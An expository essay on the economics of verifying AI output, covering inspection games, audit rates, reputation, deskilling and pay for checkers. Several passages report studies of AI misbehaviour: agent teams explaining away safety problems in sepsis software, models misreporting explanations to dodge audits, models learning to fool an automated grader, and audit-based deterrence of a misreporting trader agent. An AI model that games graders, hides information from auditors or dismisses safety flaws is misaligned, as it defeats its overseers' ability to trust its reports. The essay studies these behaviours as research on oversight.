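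A third option is to ask the language model, check its answer at a cost of k, and learn the fact if the answer is wrong. Finding an error is worth 1 − c, because the checker ends up with a correct answer worth 1 but learning it costs c. Asking with and without checking therefore have the same average payoff when the model's error rate is k/(1 − c). This is the earlier break-even rule, with damage of 1 and a repair cost of c. If learning costs 0.4 and checking costs 0.1, accuracy settles at 1 − 0.1/0.6, or 0.83, and people gain 0.83 on average whether or not they check. Learning every fact without asking first would gain them only 0.6, so nobody does it.

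This mix of askers and checkers is stable if the cost of checking, k, is less than c(1 − c), which is 0.24 in the example, and if universal checking would supply enough new knowledge to sustain the accuracy. When more people check, the next version of the language model is more accurate, so checking becomes less worthwhile and fewer people do it. If k is 0.24 or more, checking has no advantage over learning, and accuracy returns to 0.6.

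How many people check depends on how quickly knowledge goes out of date. Suppose 5 percent of facts change between versions, the language model writes 30 percent of its successor's training text, and copying introduces no further mistakes. The paper's formulas imply that about 38 percent of people check. If everyone checked, the average gain would rise from 0.83 to 0.87. But the language model would then be right 93 percent of the time, so any one person could gain 0.93 by asking without checking. People still free-ride, but on earlier checks that improved the language model.

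Group size has no effect in this paper because nobody else can correct the answer a person has just received. That assumption fits private questions to a chatbot better than a summary shared by a team. The results also assume that checks are perfect and that later versions of the AI learn from what people write. The paper's simulations match its formulas, but it did not test the balance between askers and checkers with real users.

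### When careful users follow careless ones

In the volunteer's dilemma and in the model of askers and checkers, checking is more worthwhile when fewer others do it, so some checking survives as long as the AI makes enough errors. Competition can instead make checking less worthwhile when others stop. Suppose two consultants sell reports to clients who can't judge their accuracy. If one stops checking the AI's work, that consultant can deliver more reports for the same fee, and the other loses business by continuing to check.

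Once most people accept AI output with little scrutiny, careful users are at a disadvantage and have to do the same. In *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, Hila (2026) calls this delegation lock-in and models it as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each person does better by being careless whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they were careful. Checking disappears in this game because even somebody who knows that no one else will check prefers not to, whereas in the volunteer's dilemma that person has a reason to check.

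Hila's formula for the benefit of delegating has two parts: the quality of the result relative to the effort, and the advantage of working the same way as everyone else. The second part grows with every user who joins, while the first eventually declines because undetected errors accumulate and people get worse at judging the output. Individuals may still prefer to delegate after the collective result has begun to deteriorate. This lock-in can become unstable if errors spread so far that nobody can tell good work from bad.

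Hila describes two other possible outcomes. A minority who care about accuracy or understanding may keep checking and prevent complete lock-in. Institutions may introduce audits, penalties and rules on disclosing AI use, so that people no longer benefit from being careless. Small groups have a better chance of agreeing on norms without such rules, because communication is easy and each careless member does more harm.

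The argument is conceptual, and the prisoner's dilemma follows from how Hila ranks the payoffs. Whether that ranking is realistic depends on who suffers from an error. It fits the two consultants if clients never trace mistakes back to them. It is less plausible for a team that uses its own summary, because a member who knows nobody has checked it could still be harmed by a mistake.

### Naming one checker

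A team can avoid the volunteer's dilemma by deciding who will check. Diekmann (1993) points out that a game with N players also has N equilibria in which exactly one player volunteers, but that groups usually can't reach one without coordination, which naming a checker provides. With the figures above, ten users would then together spend five minutes per output instead of losing 50.

The named person does not have to be an especially good checker. Ten users acting independently miss 46 percent of errors even though each check is perfect, so a named person who finds 60 percent would let fewer through. But that person may stop checking as the AI improves. If the AI's error rate falls to 0.4 percent, a perfect check takes the named person five minutes and saves them four on average. They then have no private reason to continue, although each check would save the ten users 40 minutes in total.

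Experiments with AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, also suggest that it matters who has responsibility. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, asked either one agent or a team of nine to build software for deciding which patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The software was supposed to catch at least 95 percent of cases while keeping costs low, but could not do both. When the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the share of cases caught was 59 percentage points lower with the team's software than with the single agent's. With two less capable models, the gaps were only about one and five points.

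Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole system for safety problems, and more likely to ignore or explain away the problems they found. Having them review one another's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every programming agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a single safety lead who could change any part of the software. The agents had no time of their own to save and suffered no damage from errors, so the experiment does not test the economic model. Agents in teams also neglected the system as a whole partly because each was assigned only one piece of it.

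Norwegian newspapers assign checking to people who already know what the AI should have written. *I have a front-row seat to Norway's cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how the regional daily Bergens Tidende uses AI to write short versions of finished stories. The reporter who wrote the story is responsible for checking the short version, and an editor then checks it too. Jan Stian Vold, the newspaper's development editor, estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and a couple of minutes, and the editor's takes a minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes.

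Vold estimates that about one in ten short versions needs a fix, usually for clumsy grammar or a missing point. At that rate, a one-minute check is worthwhile if the average flaw would otherwise do more harm than losing ten minutes of work. As far as the paper knows, it has never published a critical mistake in this way. At VG, Norway's largest newspaper, AI suggests headlines and search terms for roughly 200 new articles a day, and a second AI model checks each suggestion before a journalist does. In October 2026, the second model rejected about one in six suggestions across the newsrooms that use the system.

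Nobody timed these checks, and the research centre that Trattner directs receives funding from Bergens Tidende and from VG's owner. The figures don't show whether reporters check less carefully because they know an editor will follow. They do suggest that the choice of checker matters, because a reporter can compare the short version with a story still fresh in memory, whereas a colleague would have to read the story first. Giving the job to that colleague would raise k, which would raise the error rate below which checking isn't worthwhile.

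## What happens when AI output multiplies but attention does not?

A team that receives more AI drafts than it has time to check must choose which to check. Time spent on one draft is then unavailable for another that may need it more. The checking cost, k, can therefore rise with the volume of output even if each check takes no longer than before.

Kuhle models this for research, where AI makes papers easier to write but readers' total attention is fixed. Each author has a reputation r, the chance that one of their papers is correct. Using a correct result is worth V to a reader, and using a wrong one does damage D.

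### Which papers readers still check

A reader gains nothing by ignoring a paper. On average, the reader gains rV − (1 − r)D by trusting it, and rV − k by checking it and using it only if it is correct. Checking is better than ignoring when r is above k/V and better than trusting when r is below 1 − k/D, so readers ignore authors below the first cutoff, trust those above the second and check those in between. The second cutoff is the earlier break-even rule, because 1 − r is the author's error rate.

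Suppose V is 1 and D is 2. If k is 0.3, readers check authors with reputations between 0.30 and 0.85. If k is 0.6, they check only those between 0.60 and 0.70. When k reaches two-thirds, readers stop checking altogether, trusting authors with reputations above two-thirds and ignoring the rest.

In this model, a higher k means that fewer papers are worth checking. When writing gets easier, authors write more, and readers would need more attention than they have to check the same range of authors. k rises until readers have enough attention to check the papers that are still worth checking.

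Kuhle illustrates this with an example in which reputations are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and authors gain as much from having a paper used as from having written it. The table applies the model's formulas to this example and shows the cost of writing as a percentage of the cost at which readers have just enough attention to check everything.

| Cost of writing | Checking cost (k) | Reputations checked | Share of papers checked | Escaped-error rate |
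|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | all | 100% | 0% |
| 58% | 0.3 | 0.30–0.85 | 59% | 1.5% |
| 11% | 0.6 | 0.60–0.70 | 12% | 6.6% |
| close to 0% | close to 0.67 | almost none | close to 0% | 8.3% |

Readers check the same number of papers in every row, which is their total attention divided by the attention one check takes. The share they check falls towards zero only because the number of papers grows without limit. Authors write about five times as many papers in the third row as in the second, and readers use about 21 times as many wrong ones. Readers also ignore more good work by little-known authors. In the third row, 13 percent of all papers are correct but go unread.

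The range of authors that readers check depends on how much effort writing takes relative to the attention one check takes. If AI reduces both by the same proportion, the range stays the same. If it reduces the attention per check faster, the process reverses, and readers go back to checking established authors and start reading unknown ones. In Kuhle's example, readers can check every paper once writing takes half as much effort as at the start and a check takes a quarter of the attention.

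Kuhle cites an experiment by Huber and colleagues as evidence that reputation matters. When a paper carried only the name of its Nobel laureate co-author, 23 percent of referees recommended rejecting it, compared with 65 percent when it carried only the name of a junior co-author. This shows that referees rely on reputation, but not that they rely on it more when they are short of time. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito 2026) cites research on patent examiners that comes closer to testing the effect of time. When a promotion leaves examiners fewer hours per application, they search less and grant more patents, and those patents are less valid on average.

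Kuhle's model also holds reputations fixed. In practice, an author everyone trusts could get worse for some time before anyone noticed. AI summaries and AI referees would save readers' attention, but Kuhle finds they can also spread errors that many papers share.

### More outputs, each with fewer errors

If output triples while the AI's error rate halves, the number of errors before checking rises by half. If the attention available for checking stays fixed, errors that escape checking rise by more than half.

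Suppose a team receives 1,000 briefs a month, 1 percent of which are wrong, and has time to check 500 of them. Its checks are perfect, and errors do enough damage to make every check worthwhile. On average, the team catches five of the ten wrong briefs and misses five. If the volume then triples and the error rate halves, 15 of 3,000 briefs are wrong. The team still checks 500, so on average it catches 2.5 wrong briefs and misses 12.5. The share of all briefs that are wrong and missed has fallen from 0.5 to 0.42 percent, but their number is two and a half times as large. To keep that number at five, the AI's error rate would have to fall to 0.2 percent, a fifth of the original, although output has only tripled.

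The team may still be better off, because it has three times as many briefs and nearly all of them are right. Naito argues that the number of failures matters more than the failure rate in fields where a single error can do severe harm, such as patent examination and litigation.

Output has grown quickly in some of these fields. Naito cites a study of more than two million preprints, in which researchers who adopted language models increased their output by 24 to 89 percent, depending on field and background. The Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times the previous month's number. The trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting, though a single month is weak evidence of a trend.

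Hiring more reviewers helps for a while. If the workload grows by 30 percent a year, it takes 2.6 years to outgrow twice as many reviewers. At 15 percent a year, it takes five years. Naito's argument applies where anyone can submit work. A hospital's workload depends on how many patients it has, so its reviewers have a better chance of keeping up.

### How long expert review takes

*GDPval*, a study by OpenAI's researchers (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), estimated review times for professional work. It collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including lawyers and nurses. For 220 of these tasks, the experts reported that doing one took 404 minutes on average. Reviewing finished work took 109 minutes, and GPT-5, then OpenAI's leading model, produced a draft in about four and a half minutes.

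If an expert reviews every draft, each task takes at least 113.5 minutes. Lijo calculates that this is at most 3.56 times as fast as working by hand, however good the drafts are. An AI that produced drafts instantly would raise the limit only to about 3.7, whereas halving the review time would raise it to 6.8. A firm that wanted its experts to work ten times as fast could give them only 36 minutes to review each draft, a third of the time they took.

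Graders preferred GPT-5's work to the human expert's 39 percent of the time. If the expert reviewed one GPT-5 draft and redid the task whenever the draft was worse, the work would go only 1.12 times as fast as doing it by hand, far below the limit of 3.7. With GPT-4o, an older model that won 12.5 percent of the time, this process would take longer than working by hand. Better models bring the speed-up closer to 3.7, but only shorter or less frequent reviews can take it higher.

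The 109 minutes is an imperfect measure of checking time. Graders ranked two or more pieces of work and justified their rankings in detail, which probably takes longer than reading one piece. But they did not have to find every error, which could take even longer. Patwardhan and colleagues also assume that the expert starts again after rejecting a draft. This probably understates the savings, because other experts who rated a sample of GPT-5's losing drafts most often called them "acceptable but subpar".

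### Why skilled checkers could become scarcer

The total amount of attention has stayed the same so far, but Catalini and colleagues argue that the supply of people able to check AI's work will shrink. They compare two costs for each task in the economy. The cost to automate a task is its complexity divided by the product of computing power and recorded knowledge. The cost to verify it is the checker's wage multiplied by the time mistakes take to show, divided by the checker's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture investment may take years. Experience reduces the cost of verification because an expert can often anticipate the outcome.

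A firm automates a task if doing so costs less than the human wage, and can afford to verify the result if that costs less than its safety budget. The "verifiable share" is the share of all tasks that meet both conditions. More computing power makes automation cheaper but does not directly make verification cheaper.

Suppose there are 100 tasks, and people can afford to verify 50 of them. At first AI can do 30 tasks, including 25 of the verifiable ones. Later it can do 80, including 45 of the verifiable ones. The share of all tasks that are both automated and verifiable rises from 25 to 45 percent, but the number of automated tasks that nobody can afford to verify also rises, from 5 to 35. At a given wage, cheaper automation alone can't reduce the verifiable share. That share falls only if verification becomes more expensive, so the supply of experienced checkers matters a great deal to the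 argument.

In the model, people gain experience through education and practice, and lose it at a constant rate. Education and practice multiply each other, so no amount of education can make up for a complete lack of practice. AI removes much of the routine work that used to give juniors practice, which Catalini and colleagues call the "missing junior loop". If education and practice matter equally, cutting practice by three-quarters eventually halves the stock of experience and, at the same wage, doubles the cost of verification. This would happen slowly. If experience fades by 5 percent a year, a profession with no new practice would still have about 60 percent of its experience after ten years.

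Experts speed up the process when they correct AI's work, because their corrections become training data. An expert who refuses to provide them gains little, since a competitor will probably sell similar ones. Catalini and colleagues call this the "codifier's curse". In their equations, the corrections make automation cheaper, which leaves juniors with less routine work to learn from, though the experts keep the skill they share.

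The size of the effect depends on what counts as practice. The equation for experience leaves out time spent checking, so in the model a junior who spends a year comparing AI drafts with their sources learns nothing from it. If checking teaches people to check, the stock of experience shrinks less than the equation predicts. Catalini and colleagues include practice in simulations, which they expect AI to make good enough to replace much of the lost work.

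Their main evidence for the missing junior loop is a finding by Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations has fallen by 16 percent in relative terms. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to replace work, while employment held steady or grew where people mostly use it to support their own work. Fewer juniors now could mean fewer experienced checkers later, but employment figures don't measure skill.

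### Do experts lose skill when they use AI?

The best-known measurements come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced such a system in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The study compared 795 colonoscopies from the three months before the system was introduced with 648 performed without AI in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent.

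The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other changes over those months could have contributed. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking. Doctors also found as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as before, which is hard to explain if they had become much worse at the job. In a letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that doctors may have shifted their attention to tasks that the AI does not do. That could be a sensible use of their time, but they need to be able to spot growths unaided to catch those the AI misses. In their reply, Budzyń and two co-authors described their study as "hypothesis-generating".

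Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the colonoscopies in which a doctor found a polyp at least five millimetres across.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
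|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's results differed significantly between the first and last periods. The trial was too small to rule out a modest loss, such as a fall of about five percentage points for experienced doctors. Three of the inexperienced doctors also performed 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the last period.

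Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear when doctors work without AI again. If so, regular work without AI might preserve the skill, but a doctor who uses AI most days could still miss more when the AI fails.

*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026) summarises another study, which followed 53 doctors over three years. In colonoscopies without AI, the doctors who started with high detection rates kept improving, and the others showed no significant change. But doctors usually improve with experience, so three years of ordinary learning could hide some loss of skill from using AI.

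### Do beginners learn less?

Evidence on trainees is more relevant to the missing junior loop, but it is mixed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on measures of colonoscopy quality than those who had trained without it, but the study included only six doctors.

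Experiments outside medicine have found that some kinds of AI help do harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), researchers gave 354 people fraction problems and randomly assigned some an AI assistant that supplied answers on request. When the researchers removed the assistant without warning, those who had used it did worse on the next three problems than the control group and gave up more readily. Because the test came immediately afterwards, the results may reflect a loss of motivation as well as a failure to learn.

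How people use AI also seems to matter. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports an experiment that varied the cost of asking an AI for help with logic puzzles. People asked more often when help cost less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. Those who put more effort into solving the puzzles themselves improved more. Because people chose how much help to request, some of these differences may reflect the kind of person who asks. A review, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026), describes an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with unrestricted AI did better in maths practice but worse in a later test without it. A version of the AI designed to guide students largely prevented the harm.

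Almost all of this research measures how well people solve problems, which is a different skill from checking somebody else's solution. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* describes one study of people judging whether claims were true. They did better while using AI, but over several weeks they became less accurate on new claims they judged immediately afterwards. None of the experiments in the review tested whether people could still check work unaided after a substantial delay.

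*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (2026) surveyed AI users three times and asked them directly about checking. Their reported confidence in verifying answers to difficult problems fell from 85.7 to 68.1 percent. They may have become worse at checking or learned how hard it was.

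## Does being checked change what producers deliver?

How often AI output is wrong can depend on how careful its producers are. A developer chooses how long to test a model before releasing it, a vendor chooses which model to run, and a worker chooses whether to read an AI draft before handing it in. Each has more reason to be careful if a check is likely. But the more careful they are, the less the checker gains from checking.

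### The inspection game

Avenhaus and colleagues survey inspection games, which describe this kind of conflict. In a simple version, a vendor supplies AI-drafted reports to a client. Careful work has no defects. Cutting corners saves the vendor g but always leaves a defect, and the vendor pays a penalty F if the client finds it. A check costs the client k and always finds a defect in time. A missed defect does damage D. Each side chooses without knowing what the other has done.

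Suppose the vendor gains g by cutting corners and loses F if a check catches it. If the client checks with probability p, cutting corners gains the vendor g − pF on average, so the vendor is indifferent between cutting corners and being careful when p = g/F. Each check takes the client k and saves it D if the report is defective. If a share d of the reports is defective, the client is indifferent between checking and not checking when d = k/D. Let g be 20, F 400, k 5 and D 1,000, all measured in minutes' worth of work. The client then checks 5 percent of reports, and 0.5 percent are defective. At any other rate of checking, the vendor would always be careful or always cut corners, and the client would then want to change the rate.

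Here the vendor's choices bring the defect rate to exactly k/D, the break-even error rate from the simple rule. When the AI alone determined the error rate, it could be above or below that level.

| Change from the example | Reports checked | Reports defective | Escaped-error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 0.5% | 0.475% |
| Penalty doubles to 800 | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.488% |
| Saving from cutting corners doubles to 40 | 10% | 0.5% | 0.45% |
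| Checking cost halves to 2.5 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.238% |
| Damage doubles to 2,000 | 5% | 0.25% | 0.238% |

Doubling the penalty halves the number of reports the client checks. The defect rate stays the same, so slightly more errors go undetected. Halving the cost of a check halves the defect rate, although the client checks no more often. In both cases, changing one side's costs changes only the other side's behaviour.

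### Do penalties really make no difference?

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability in Political Analysis*, argued that the chance of being caught speeding is unlike the chance of rain, because police respond to what drivers do. He called treating the police like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy", and he criticised the economic theory of crime, in which heavier penalties mean fewer offences, for making this mistake. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, notes that many field studies failed to find that effect of heavier penalties, and that the inspection game could explain why.

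Critics replied that the result depends on how the game is set up, a dispute Franckx (2002) reviews in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices*. Hirshleifer and Rasmusen, two of the critics, pointed out that Tsebelis gave both sides all-or-nothing choices, and that penalties do reduce crime when both choose from a continuous range. In the vendor and client example, if each further check burdens the client more than the last, as it would for a team short of time, the defect rate depends on the burden of the last check. Doubling the penalty means fewer checks, so the last one is less of a burden. If that burden falls from five minutes to four, the defect rate falls from 0.5 to 0.4 percent.

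Large changes in the penalty can also matter. A vendor who saves 20 by cutting corners and loses only 10 when caught will cut corners every time, even if the client checks everything. Raising the penalty to 400 would reduce the defect rate from 100 to 0.5 percent. In Franckx's own model, where people can comply to different degrees, the penalties determine which degrees of compliance they choose between, but small changes in the penalties do not affect how often they choose each. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) answered his critics with two more models, in which penalties again changed what the police did but not the amount of crime.

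The result also changes if the inspector keeps the fines. *Governing AI Forgetting* (2026) models an auditor who checks whether an AI company has removed people's data from a trained model as required, and it counts the expected fines as part of the auditor's gain. If the client in the example received the vendor's penalty, finding a defect would be worth 1,400 instead of 1,000. The defect rate would fall to 0.36 percent, and raising the penalty would lower it further.

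People may not behave as the game predicts either. *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports laboratory experiments in which punishment did deter, and attributes this to the limits of people's strategic reasoning. A harsher contract works if the client doesn't foresee that it will make the vendor more careful, and so keeps checking as before. *Does Punishment Matter?*, which rebuilds Tsebelis's game from mainly British research on crime, finds that the severity of punishment may affect offending, but that rewarding people who obey the law reduces it more reliably.

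### Announcing the audit rate in advance

The equilibrium is bad for the client, who loses as much as if they checked every report. Checking a report takes five minutes, and leaving it unchecked causes damage equivalent to five minutes of the client's time on average. The vendor gains nothing from being able to cut corners.

Now suppose the client announces that it will check a random 6 percent of reports, and the vendor believes it. Cutting corners would save the vendor 20 but cost it 24 on average, so the vendor is always careful. The client spends 0.3 minutes per report and receives no defects. Larger penalties also become useful again. If F were 800, the client could announce 3 percent and spend half as much time checking.

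The client's promise to check reports is hard to keep. Once the vendor is careful, each check wastes five minutes, so a client who decides case by case will skip it. A vendor who foresees this goes back to doing careless work. Avenhaus and colleagues call an inspector who can make a binding announcement a "leader". A contract could bind the client, or software could pick which reports to check and record whether somebody checked them.

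Another solution is to delegate the checking. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, considers a government that can't commit to a detailed plan for auditing taxpayers. If it hands the audits to a manager whose pay depends on totals everyone can observe, it can do as well as if it had committed to the plan. It would do worse by committing to those totals itself.

However, the manager needs the right incentives. An inspector who earned a bonus for each defect found and bore none of the damage would rather announce a checking rate of 4 percent than 6, because at 6 percent there would be no defects to find. *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime* (Andreozzi, 2004) likewise finds that the game still has surprising results when the inspector can commit in advance.

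### Why random audits can be enough

An agreement made in advance can also set a different audit rate for each kind of report. In Townsend's model, the origin of the term "costly state verification", only a project's owner sees how well it has done, unless the owner pays for an audit that reveals the result to an investor. The two agree beforehand on when an audit will take place and how much the owner will pay the investor.

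Suppose the project returns either 200 or 100, and the owner owes the investor 100 after a good year and 40 after a bad one. Without audits, the owner would always report a bad year. The two could agree to audit every report of a bad year and no report of a good one. That would keep the owner honest but take more audits than necessary, because the owner would lose far more from being caught in a lie than it could gain by lying.

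If a detected lie costs the owner the whole return, auditing 37.5 percent of reports of a bad year is enough to remove the expected gain from lying. An owner who lies after a good year then has a 62.5 percent chance of keeping 160 and otherwise keeps nothing. That averages 100, the same as telling the truth. Fewer audits would deter an owner who dislikes risk. Townsend imagined both sides relying on a machine or an urn with known odds to select the audits, so that neither could decide afterwards whom to audit.

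A producer who can influence the odds of being checked may do so by misreporting. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies language models that report which parts of a question influenced their answers. A verifier tests some of these reports by changing one part of the question and seeing whether the answer changes. The tests are noisy, so even an honest report usually loses some points. If the verifier tests mainly the parts that a model reports as important, the model scores best by reporting that nothing was important, which avoids the tests.

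Spreading the tests, or just a small share of them, independently of the report removes this advantage. When Zhang and colleagues explicitly told five commercial models the payoffs, the models almost always switched between hiding influences and reporting them truthfully when the audit rule changed.

The same problem could affect reviewers who inspect an AI's least confident answers first, as in Ahuja's calculation. If a vendor benefits from avoiding checks, it can tune its system to express more confidence. Randomly checking a few confident answers would make that less rewarding.

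### Deposits and reputation

People who pay for an AI service usually can't see which model answered them. *IMMACULATE* (2026) lists ways a provider could save money, such as substituting a cheaper model or running the promised one at lower numerical precision. It proposes that an auditor pose as an ordinary user and send random queries, and it assumes that a dishonest provider cheats on at least 10 percent of them. By the same arithmetic as in Lijo's audits, 29 conclusive tests would have a 95 percent chance of exposing such a provider, but it would take about 600 to have the same chance if the provider cheated on only 0.5 percent of queries.

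Some services require providers to put up a deposit, and a verifier re-runs a random share of queries. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) describes the usual test of such a scheme, which is that the audit rate multiplied by the penalty must at least equal the saving from cheating. This is the same condition as in the inspection game. The paper shows that meeting it does not guarantee honesty when the provider answers many queries, partly because each penalty is a fraction of the remaining deposit. If the penalty is 40 percent, a provider with a deposit of 1,000 loses 400 the first time and 240 the second. When cheating saves 20, the audit rate needed to deter it therefore rises from 5 to 8.3 percent.

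Customers can also discipline a producer by leaving. In *Agentic AI and Hallucinations*, Iyidogan and Ozkes (2025) model firms that buy answers from AI developers and resell them. A reseller can verify an answer before passing it on, but its customers can't see whether it has. A customer who receives a false answer notices and never comes back. The reseller therefore verifies only as much as the future profit from keeping customers justifies, and not at all if it places no value on future profit.

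This works only if resellers earn a profit they don't want to lose. In the paper's numerical example, the cheaper of two AI models is wrong 20 percent of the time, and a correct answer is worth 1 to a casual customer and 3 to one with more at stake. As the second group grows, resellers verify more, up to a limit. At that limit, the paper's formulas give an error rate of about 5 percent with the cheaper model, though the rate stated in its text is below 2 percent. The price is about 0.87, made up of 0.05 for the AI, 0.49 for verification and 0.33 in profit. Casual customers gain almost nothing at that price, so resellers can't charge more for further verification without losing them.

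If competition removed the profit of 0.33 per answer, resellers would have no reason to verify. The profit needed also depends on how much resellers value future profit. The example assumes that they value the next period's profit at 95 percent of current profit. At 75 percent, the same amount of verification would require a profit of about 1.24 per answer, more than an answer is worth to a casual customer.

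Iyidogan and Ozkes conclude that markets with many high-stakes customers, such as law and medicine, will have more verification and higher prices. They assume that customers notice errors immediately, but customers in those markets may take years to discover an error, or may never trace it to the reseller. However, they also assume that new customers know nothing about past errors, so public reviews could make reputation more powerful than their model predicts.

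### Can audits discipline an AI model?

Developers can build penalties for caught errors into an AI model's training, even though the model itself doesn't lose money. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) sets up an inspection game between a model that writes programs and another that looks for bugs. In the equilibrium, a heavier penalty for bad programs again reduces auditing and leaves bad programs just as frequent. Training may not settle at that equilibrium, so the researchers used an algorithm to keep adjusting the rewards.

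During training, the share of attempts in which the first model submitted wrong code fell from 62 to 29 percent. With fixed rewards, the share ended at about 60 percent. On a separate set of problems, the model trained with changing rewards also submitted less wrong code, but it declined more problems and solved fewer overall than a model trained with a fixed reward for correct code. The researchers trained each version only once.

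A developer can keep to an audit rate more easily than a client can, because the training software carries out the audits. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used such audits to compare frequent mild penalties with rare severe ones. Their models learned from an automated grader that could be fooled. For a random share of answers, a more reliable grader replaced that grader's score and penalized the model if the original score had been much too high. The researchers varied the share of answers audited and adjusted the penalty so that the product of the two stayed constant.

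These combinations did not all deter equally, although the inspection game predicts that they would. AI judges compared each trained model's answers with those it gave before this training. They preferred the new answers 66.6 percent of the time without audits, 67.2 percent with audits of 2 percent of answers and large fines, and 71.4 percent with audits of 20 percent and small fines. Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to the fact that a few huge fines can dominate a training step. The models had only one to two billion parameters, so larger ones may respond differently.

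It is less clear whether the prospect of a check improves the behavior of a model that has finished training. In *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) had two agents running on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, play a trader and a risk manager. The trader proposed deals and made up to four claims about each, for example that the risk was within the limit. The risk manager audited 30 percent of proposals at random. About 1 percent or fewer of the approved deals broke the rules, whether an audit covered one claim or all four. The researchers conclude that the threat of a spot check kept the trader honest.

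Their results support a weaker conclusion. In the main experiment, fewer than 1 percent of approved deals broke the rules even when the risk manager audited nothing. The audits of a single claim never failed, so they caught no false claims. Misreporting would also have been profitable under two of the three sets of rewards they tried. In one, the trader earned 2 for an undetected bad deal and lost 1 for a detected one. With at most a 30 percent chance of detection, misreporting would have gained the trader at least 1.1 on average, before a small deduction for writing the claims. Yet bad approvals stayed at 0.4 percent, which suggests that GPT-4.1 reported honestly for reasons other than the audits.

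### Errors that do not respond to checking

The game applies when producers can prevent defects, expect checks and bear the penalty, whether a contract or liability law imposes it. It fits a vendor tempted to substitute a cheaper model and a worker who can read a draft before submitting it. The ordinary mistakes of a finished AI model are more like Tsebelis's rain, because a reader's plan to check a draft does not make the model more accurate while it writes. Checks then reduce later errors only if somebody uses the results to retrain or replace the model.

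Many defects come from both AI errors and producers cutting corners, and a better AI can then lead to less care. Suppose even a careful vendor's reports are wrong 1 percent of the time because of AI errors that the vendor can't prevent. That is above the client's break-even rate of 0.5 percent, so the client checks every report. The vendor never cuts corners because it would certainly be caught, and no errors get past the client.

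If the AI improves until careful reports are wrong only 0.2 percent of the time, checking every report is no longer worthwhile. The client checks about 5 percent, and the vendor does careless work just often enough to raise the defect rate back to 0.5 percent. The escaped-error rate rises from zero to 0.475 percent, and the client still loses five minutes per report. If the client instead committed to checking a random 6 percent of reports, the vendor would stay careful. The escaped-error rate would be 0.19 percent, and the client would lose about 2.2 minutes per report to checks and damage combined.

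## Can an employer pay people to keep checking an AI that is rarely wrong?

An employer who hires people to check AI output sees what they hand in, but usually not how carefully they read it. If the AI is right 99 percent of the time, a worker who approves everything unread also hands in correct work 99 percent of the time. Wharton professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon studied this problem in a 2025 paper, assuming that AI fails rarely and unpredictably and that checking takes effort. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the pay needed to keep people checking then rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

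### Paying for correct work

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) gives a more general version of the result. In its model, a worker knows the AI's error rate, q, and how their pay is set, and chooses the level of effort that leaves them best off. The employer sees only whether the finished work is correct, and can't set negative pay.

Suppose the worker's effort, e, is the chance that they catch an error, and that this effort costs them e²/2 dollars per output. Catching half of all errors then costs them 12.5 cents per output. If the employer pays R dollars for each correct output, and q is the chance that the AI's output is wrong, a little more effort raises the worker's expected pay at a rate of Rq and their costs at a rate of e. The worker stops where the two rates are equal, so e = Rq. To get the worker to catch half of all errors, the employer has to pay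 0.5/q dollars for each correct output.

| AI error rate (q) | Pay per correct output | Average pay, worker who catches half the errors | Average pay, worker who approves everything | Pay per error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5 | $4.75 | $4.50 | $95 |
| 1% | $50 | $49.75 | $49.50 | $9,950 |
| 0.1% | $500 | $499.75 | $499.50 | $999,500 |

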